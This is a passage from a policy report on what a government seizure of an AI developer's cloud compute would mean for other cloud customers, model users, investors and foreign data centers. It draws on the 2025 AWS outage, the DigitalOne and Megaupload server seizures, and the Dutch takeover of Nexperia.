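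Even a site with one tenant may rely on the provider's account system, storage, network and engineers elsewhere. This arrangement is common because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*), and all three also run large general cloud businesses.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's oldest and biggest group of data centers is in Northern Virginia. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, customers using it lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two automated programs that were updating the database's internet address at the same time. The slower program overwrote new records with old ones. The faster one then deleted the old records as out of date,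 which left the database with no address.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for fixing this.

Servers already running stayed up throughout, but customers could not start new ones for hours. This hurt any company that needed to add machines for the day's traffic or replace failed ones. A frontier training run would need replacement machines within a day, because some of its chips fail every day.

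The fault also affected customers outside Virginia. Some could not sign in to Amazon's management website. For about an hour and a half, users worldwide could not run queries on Redshift, a data analysis service, with one common type of login, because Redshift checked those logins with a system in Virginia.

During an Amazon Web Services outage, people could not check flight times on airline apps or send payments on Venmo. The tracking site Downdetector received 11 million reports of problems, about 3 million of them from the United States, according to CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals*. Because this is a count of complaints, it doesn't show how many people or businesses lost service.

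A takeover would not necessarily cause a similar outage. An accident in shared software caused this one, and a government that took over Project Rainier could leave Amazon in charge of that software. If the government took over all of Amazon's cloud business, it would become responsible for systems that Amazon's engineers struggled to restart. Keeping those engineers, as Sawyer kept the steel companies' staff, would matter more than possessing the buildings.

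### Servers that the government removed or froze

American officials have twice caused serious trouble for bystanders by acting against a single customer of a hosting company.

At 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011, FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss web host DigitalOne leased space. DigitalOne's chief executive said the FBI wanted one client but had taken servers used by "tens of clients" (Kopytoff, 2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*). He said his company had provided the information needed to find the right server, and he guessed that the agents had mistaken an enclosure, which holds many servers, for a single one. No DigitalOne employee was there, and the company learned of the raid three hours after it began.

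The websites of 120 other companies were still down 35 hours after the FBI raided the web host DigitalOne, its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Most of DigitalOne's customers were hosting companies with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, so the total number of affected sites was probably much higher.

Early reports were that the agents took three enclosures or entire racks. DigitalOne later said they had taken only one enclosure, with 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). If so, removing one enclosure disrupted more than a hundred companies.

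Customers with a spare copy of their data recovered fastest. Pinboard, a bookmarking site, lost its main database server but had a full copy of the data on another machine. It was offline for several hours and had reduced features for about four days, according to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). It got the server back after about a day.

The damage lasted much longer after the United States charged the operators of Megaupload, a file-storage service, with criminal copyright infringement in January 2012. Megaupload rented 1,103 servers from Carpathia, an American hosting company. The servers held about 25 million gigabytes of data. Investigators searched nearly 570 of them in Virginia, copied some of the data and left the machines in place. Canadian police removed some servers in Toronto.

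Eight days after the search, the US government announced that it no longer controlled the Virginia servers. Carpathia, which had ended Megaupload's contract, would normally have erased the machines and rented them to somebody else. But Megaupload wanted the data for its defense, film studios wanted it as possible evidence, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted lawful users to get their files back. The government and the studios objected to giving the servers to Megaupload, and the government would not take them itself.

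Carpathia Hosting said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that keeping the servers powered and connected cost about $9,000 a day. At that rate, it would have spent the servers' entire book value of $1.25 million in less than five months. Carpathia had no way to read the files, so it could not separate the lawful ones from the rest and could only delete the data.

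Megaupload's users got little help. According to the EFF, they had no notice that they might lose their data and no clear way to recover it. In the US government's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012), prosecutors called the situation of one user, Kyle Goodwin, "unfortunate" but argued that the criminal case was the wrong place to resolve it. They noted that Megaupload had warned users not to store their only copy of a file there. TorrentFreak (2014) reported that a reporter who had asked the court six times for his work files still did not have them more than two years after the raid. By then, a Dutch host, Leaseweb, had wiped hundreds of other Megaupload servers.

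The FBI removed machines in the DigitalOne case, and the Megaupload case left machines frozen. A government that wanted a developer's models might instead keep the machines running with the same technicians, since moving a large cluster would stop the work. The Megaupload case is a better guide to a takeover meant to stop a developer. Businesses store documents, past conversations and customized models with developers, and they could lose access while the government, the developer and the provider argued about who was responsible for the files.

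### The government's own work

Federal agencies would be among the customers at risk. Ramzanali notes that cloud outages have halted government services and grounded flights. The military also relies on the companies that supply frontier developers. For example, its Maven intelligence system was running Claude on Amazon's cloud in February 2026.

A president who took over Amazon's cloud business to control Anthropic would also be taking over one of the government's own suppliers. This might do no harm if Amazon's staff stayed and the contracts remained in force. But if engineers resigned or officials moved them to Anthropic's clusters, military systems and civilian agencies could lose support at the same time as Amazon's other customers.

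A rated order carries a smaller risk of the same kind. A civilian agency with an ordinary cloud contract has no more priority than any other unrated customer. If the Pentagon ordered a large block of accelerators, the provider might have to take some from a weather or health agency that was using them for research. Commerce could prevent this by rating the agency's work too, but someone would have to notice the conflict first.

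### Businesses that use the developer's models

A takeover would disrupt businesses that rely on the developer's models even if no data center changed hands. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by usage. If the government reserved Claude for the military, these customers could lose access to it within minutes.

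Many Claude customers use the model through a cloud provider. They may not have an Anthropic account, and their data and billing may be with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An order that closed customers' accounts with Anthropic might miss them, but stopping the provider from serving Claude would cut them off, along with the provider's own products that use the model.

Some customers could switch models quickly. By January 2026, according to Microsoft, more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. These customers may already have tested their software with both, but a customer that has used a second model for one task may not be ready to move everything to it. A bank that needs to check a new model before letting it handle customer complaints might take weeks to switch.

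Rival developers would also need machines to serve the new customers. The obvious source would be the accelerators that had been serving Claude, but the government might be using them after a takeover.

A business would find it harder to leave the provider than to change models. Moving large amounts of data takes time, and Ramzanali points out that providers charge fees to move it out and that tools differ between providers. Most customers of a seized provider would therefore stay for a while, even if they distrusted its new managers.

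### Providers' revenue and debt

Investors have paid for much of the data center construction because they expect OpenAI and Anthropic to keep paying their bills. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion in signed AI computing contracts and attributes about 89 percent of it to the two developers. The total includes some contracts at their maximum amount.

Microsoft's exposure is the easiest to estimate. Its commercial remaining performance obligation was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. This is revenue that business customers have contracted for and Microsoft has not yet earned. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment equals about 37 percent of that, and Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum brings the share to about 44 percent. The true share could be higher or lower, because OpenAI has already used part of its commitment and may have other contracts with Microsoft.

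Microsoft could survive losing these customers because it earned $36.6 billion in profit that quarter and sells many other things. Oracle depends more on a single AI customer, OpenAI, which accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire lists for Oracle. Oracle has also borrowed heavily to build what OpenAI ordered. Amazon's $248 billion is split between OpenAI and Anthropic, so if the government took over one, the other would still be paying.

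*Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30 percent of its revenue in the September quarter. For Nebius, another company that rents out accelerators, the figure was 33 percent. Both companies identify these customers only by letter, so the percentages don't prove that either company depends on OpenAI or Anthropic. The percentages also cover only past revenue, and future contracts could be more or less concentrated.

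Smaller companies may have no other business to rely on. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding It Up* that AI developers' commitment to Nscale is 3,133 times Nscale's annual revenue. If a takeover ended that commitment before Nscale had built the data centers, Nscale would lose most of its reason to build them, and lenders might refuse to finance the remaining construction.

Share prices would probably react first. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that investors had heard. The gap came from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent, according to CNBC figures cited by Cape Fear Advisors. The report may not have caused the falls, but if a dispute about accounting can move these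 shares, news of a government takeover of OpenAI surely would.

Lenders would be slower to lose money, because they would do so only if a developer or provider missed payments, which might take months. Guarantors such as Broadcom, which backs debt on chips bought for Anthropic's use, would then cover some of the losses.

Google owns a stake in Anthropic, rents compute to it and guarantees rent on data centers for it. A takeover that drove away Anthropic's customers could reduce the value of that stake, put Google's cloud revenue at risk and leave Google paying the rent it guaranteed.

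Lenders might instead consider their loans safer than before if the government promised to pay a developer's bills. In jhallard's scenario, officials make this promise because a failure at Anthropic would disrupt the companies that investors rely on to justify their AI spending. Taxpayers would then bear most of the financial damage.

### Who is affected, and how soon

The table compares orders that keep the developer's models running. In every row, an order to shut the models down would immediately hurt their users.

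| Government action | Provider's other customers | Users of the developer's models | Investors and lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service order for machines the developer already uses | Little effect, except on customers waiting for those machines | Little effect at first | Little effect if the provider is sure of payment |
| Service order for extra machines | Other AI customers lose capacity on the delivery date | Little effect, unless the government uses the machines for something else | Little effect on the provider, but delays could hurt displaced companies within months |
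| Possession of one dedicated site | Usually unaffected; problems within hours or days if officials disrupt shared systems | Immediate loss if officials give the machines other work | Share prices fall the same day; the site's lenders face uncertainty until they know who will pay |
| Possession of a whole provider | Everyone at risk; outages within minutes after a serious mistake, slower decline if staff leave | Users of every model the provider hosts are at risk | Prices fall across the industry the same day |

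### What a narrow order would have to specify

Supporters of a takeover could reply that nearly all of this harm is avoidable, because a government that wanted Anthropic's compute at Project Rainier could order Amazon to keep supplying it and leave everything else alone. This reply is strong for capacity that Anthropic already uses, since nobody else would have to give up machines.

The order would have to identify the machines by site and serial number, or by the account using them, and specify how many the government needed and for how long. A broader order for "all facilities used by Anthropic" could cover Amazon's worldwide account system. The order would also have to specify which shared services Amazon must keep supplying to the site, such as network connections, storage, software updates and repairs. Otherwise, the government could have 700,000 chips but be unable to start a job on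 them.

Amazon's own staff should make any changes to the machines. DigitalOne's experience shows that accurate information about a server does little good if the people in the building misunderstand the equipment. The order could also forbid officials from opening other customers' files and require Amazon to warn them before doing anything that might interrupt another customer's service.

An order that lists the machines the government may control, and leaves the rest to the provider, would be safer than a broad order that exempts hospitals, banks and emergency services. A list of exemptions would miss some customers who depend on the provider without knowing it. Craig Shue, a computer scientist, told CBS News that many customers may not have known that a service they used depended on Amazon until it failed.

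Businesses that use the developer's models would need separate protection. The order could require the developer and its providers to keep serving existing customers, or at least give them time to retrieve their files and change models. It would also have to specify who would be responsible for stored data if the service closed. Otherwise, a provider could end up like Carpathia, which paid to keep files it could neither read nor safely delete.

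A narrow order becomes harder to write as the government's needs grow. Keeping today's models running might require only the machines that already serve them, but training the next model could require a larger cluster that another developer has reserved. That developer would lose the cluster even if the order named it precisely.

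## When the data centers are in another country

Even a precisely drafted American order has no direct force over a data center in Norway or Abu Dhabi. This limit would not yet be a serious problem for a US government that took over a frontier developer, because most of the machines these developers use are in the United States. It will matter more if developers carry out their plans to build abroad.

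### How much frontier compute is abroad

According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union hosted less than 5 percent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana.

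In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest are all in the United States and account for about 28 percent of that power. Anthropic uses the top two, SpaceX's Colossus II in Memphis and Project Rainier. The largest foreign sites are two in Johor, Malaysia, run by the Singapore company DayOne. Together they account for about 6 percent of the total, based on figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The map lists no user for either site.

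Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how much of each developer's compute is abroad. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, looked for one while writing *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* and found no good estimates, but it notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. The quarter of world compute outside the United States also includes Chinese companies' machines. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably have well below a quarter of their compute abroad.

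OpenAI's largest foreign project is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. The chips there will probably belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in December 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old. That first phase would provide the computing power of about 253,000 H100 chips, or 15 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The full one-gigawatt project, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028, would equal about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

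OpenAI has been more cautious in Europe. It had planned to take about half of a 230-megawatt data center in Narvik, Norway, but could not agree on terms with its British owner, Nscale. Microsoft took the capacity instead, and OpenAI will rent it through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026). OpenAI also put its British Stargate project on hold in April, apparently because of energy costs and regulation.

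| Site | Owner or operator | User | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, probably | OpenAI | Under construction; first phase due in December 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Microsoft, which will rent capacity to OpenAI | More than 30,000 extra Nvidia GPUs due in 2027 |
| Sines, Portugal | Start Campus (site) and Nscale (chips) | Microsoft | More than 66,000 extra Nvidia GPUs due from late 2027 |
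| Stargate UK | Nscale | OpenAI, as planned | On hold |

Developers build abroad partly to get computing capacity sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Before the war with Iran, a project in the United Arab Emirates took about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a long war would drop the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries as a place to build.

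### What an American order can do abroad

An American court can punish an American company for disobeying an order, even if obeying it would mean acting in another country. In 2013, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States without going to the data center there. Microsoft fought the warrant up to the Supreme Court, but Congress ended the case in 2018 by requiring American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

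A president could use the same kind of control over a provider's American managers. If he ordered Microsoft to stop serving a developer, Microsoft could close the developer's accounts in every country from its headquarters. An order to keep serving the developer is less certain to work. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the provider could argue that a rated order under the Defense Production Act does not cover machines in Portugal. The government would reply that the order binds the American parent, which can instruct its subsidiaries.

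The reply is weaker where the provider itself rents the machines. At Narvik, a rated order to Microsoft would bind Microsoft, but Nscale is a British company operating under Norwegian law. The Pentagon has arrangements with Britain, Norway and other countries under which each side can ask the other's companies to give its defense orders priority, but companies there generally take part by choice. A federal official could not take possession of the Narvik site with an order like Sawyer's, because the order would have no legal force in Norway.

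The host state can also forbid a company to comply with its home government's orders. In 1982, President Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser Industries, a Texas company, told its French subsidiary to stop work. The French government then ordered the subsidiary to deliver, and three compressors left for the Soviet Union in August. The United States then cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, but Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November. Dresser's managers could not obey both governments, and France had jurisdiction over the factory and the port.

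Export controls give the United States a different kind of influence, because its rules still apply to advanced American chips after they leave the country. Officials can refuse licenses for new chips and restrict the supply of parts and software. Stargate UAE is particularly exposed because the reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for American technology.

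This pressure works slowly, because refusing a license blocks next year's chips but leaves the chips already in Abu Dhabi running until they fail. Export controls, like the June order against Anthropic and the November rule on remote access to chips, are also better at stopping computing than at making anyone supply it.

Redwood Research argues that a developer could not escape American control by moving abroad. The president could block the export of its chips and weights, and freeze transactions in which foreigners had an interest. Even a developer that did leave would remain exposed if it kept renting from American providers. The argument is persuasive about how the government could disable a developer, but these powers would not help the government keep a model running in Abu Dhabi if G42 had stopped cooperating.

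### A takeover by the host government

A host government can send police to a data center, replace the managers and forbid anyone to remove equipment. The Emirati government might not need to do this, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

The developer would still be in San Francisco, with its researchers, its code and its own copies of the weights. Its engineers could revoke the site's credentials and stop sending new models. If the site had been serving users, a copy of the weights would be there too, probably encrypted in storage but readable by the chips while the model ran. Technicians with physical access might extract it. If they succeeded, the host would have one finished model that it could use for years but would struggle to improve.

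The accelerators would be worth more to most governments. Nvidia's chips can run many companies' models, so a host government could use them for its own AI projects or for models with published weights. Amazon's Trainium chips would be less useful because the host would need software and support from Amazon.

OpenAI could probably absorb the loss of Stargate UAE's first phase. Losing the whole site in 2028 would be far more serious, particularly if OpenAI had moved a training run there, since few other clusters would be large enough to take over the work.

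A government other than the developer's or the host country's can also take a data center out of service. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the planned campus across the country and may build parts of it underground.

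### How the Netherlands took control of Nexperia

No government has yet taken over a frontier developer whose machines were in another country. The closest test involved Nexperia, a company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes cheap, simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it in 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain, but in 2025 it packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China, mainly at its own plant in Dongguan.

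Dutch officials came to fear that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving Nexperia's technology and production to China. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. It did not transfer shares to the state or put officials in charge of the factories.

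The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, went further. At the request of some of Nexperia's managers, it suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished components. The unit told its employees they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands. Later that month, Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. As a result, the head office could not package its wafers in the usual quantities, and the Dongguan plant would run short of wafers to package.

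Carmakers ran short of parts within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Other manufacturers make similar components, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, even if the part costs only a few cents.

China began to allow some exports for civilian use after President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, and called this a gesture of goodwill. China's export ban was probably not the only reason for the suspension, because the dispute had become part of wider trade talks. The day before the Dutch order, the United States had extended its export restrictions to Nexperia and other companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms.

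### Lawsuits in two countries

The court's measures stayed in force after the minister's order ended, so Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, and the company's two halves have been fighting ever since. Zhang (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, reports that Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out or helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch side. A 2021 Chinese law uses the same phrase and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps apply such measures against them.

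A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, the state-run Global Times reported in September in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said its daily operations were not affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

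In November, Nexperia began its own case in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two of Nexperia's Chinese companies. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia accuses them of building a competing supply chain in China. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech denies this and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors.

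On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). By then, Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

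### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Dutch authorities could not make Nexperia's Dongguan plant produce for them, even though Nexperia owned the plant, as Bethlehem Steel owned its furnaces. The plant's managers had the machines, the workers and the support of the local government. The head office could stop sending wafers, but that made the chip shortage worse. An AI developer that uses data centers in another country usually starts from a weaker position than Nexperia did, because it only rents the machines.

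The United States would be in a much better position than the Netherlands was, since most of the compute its developers use is in the country. Britain would be closer to the Dutch position if it tried to take over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. British ministers could give orders to the managers and researchers there, but Google could close those employees' accounts from California. Google would also still have the weights and most of the machines, and the American government might forbid it to cooperate.

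The comparison is weakest on speed. Carmakers needed months to approve other suppliers' parts, and China's export ban would have done much less damage if Nexperia could have moved its packaging quickly. A developer can copy a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If it has free machines in another country and its software runs on them, it can start serving users from there the same day, though a training run is harder to move.

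A seized data center would depend less on the developer than Nexperia's Dongguan plant did on Nexperia. The plant needed a steady supply of wafers and had to find other suppliers to replace the European ones. A host government could load a different model onto the center's Nvidia chips within days, and it might not need replacement chips from the United States for years.

For cloud providers, the lawsuits may be the most useful part of the case, because they show that a company can face a large claim in one country for obeying the authorities in another. The Defense Production Act protects a provider from damages claims in American courts for obeying a rated order, but a Norwegian or Emirati court would not have to apply that protection. If Microsoft took machines in Narvik from a European customer to fill a Pentagon order, the customer could sue in Europe, where Microsoft has substantial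 assets that a court could freeze.
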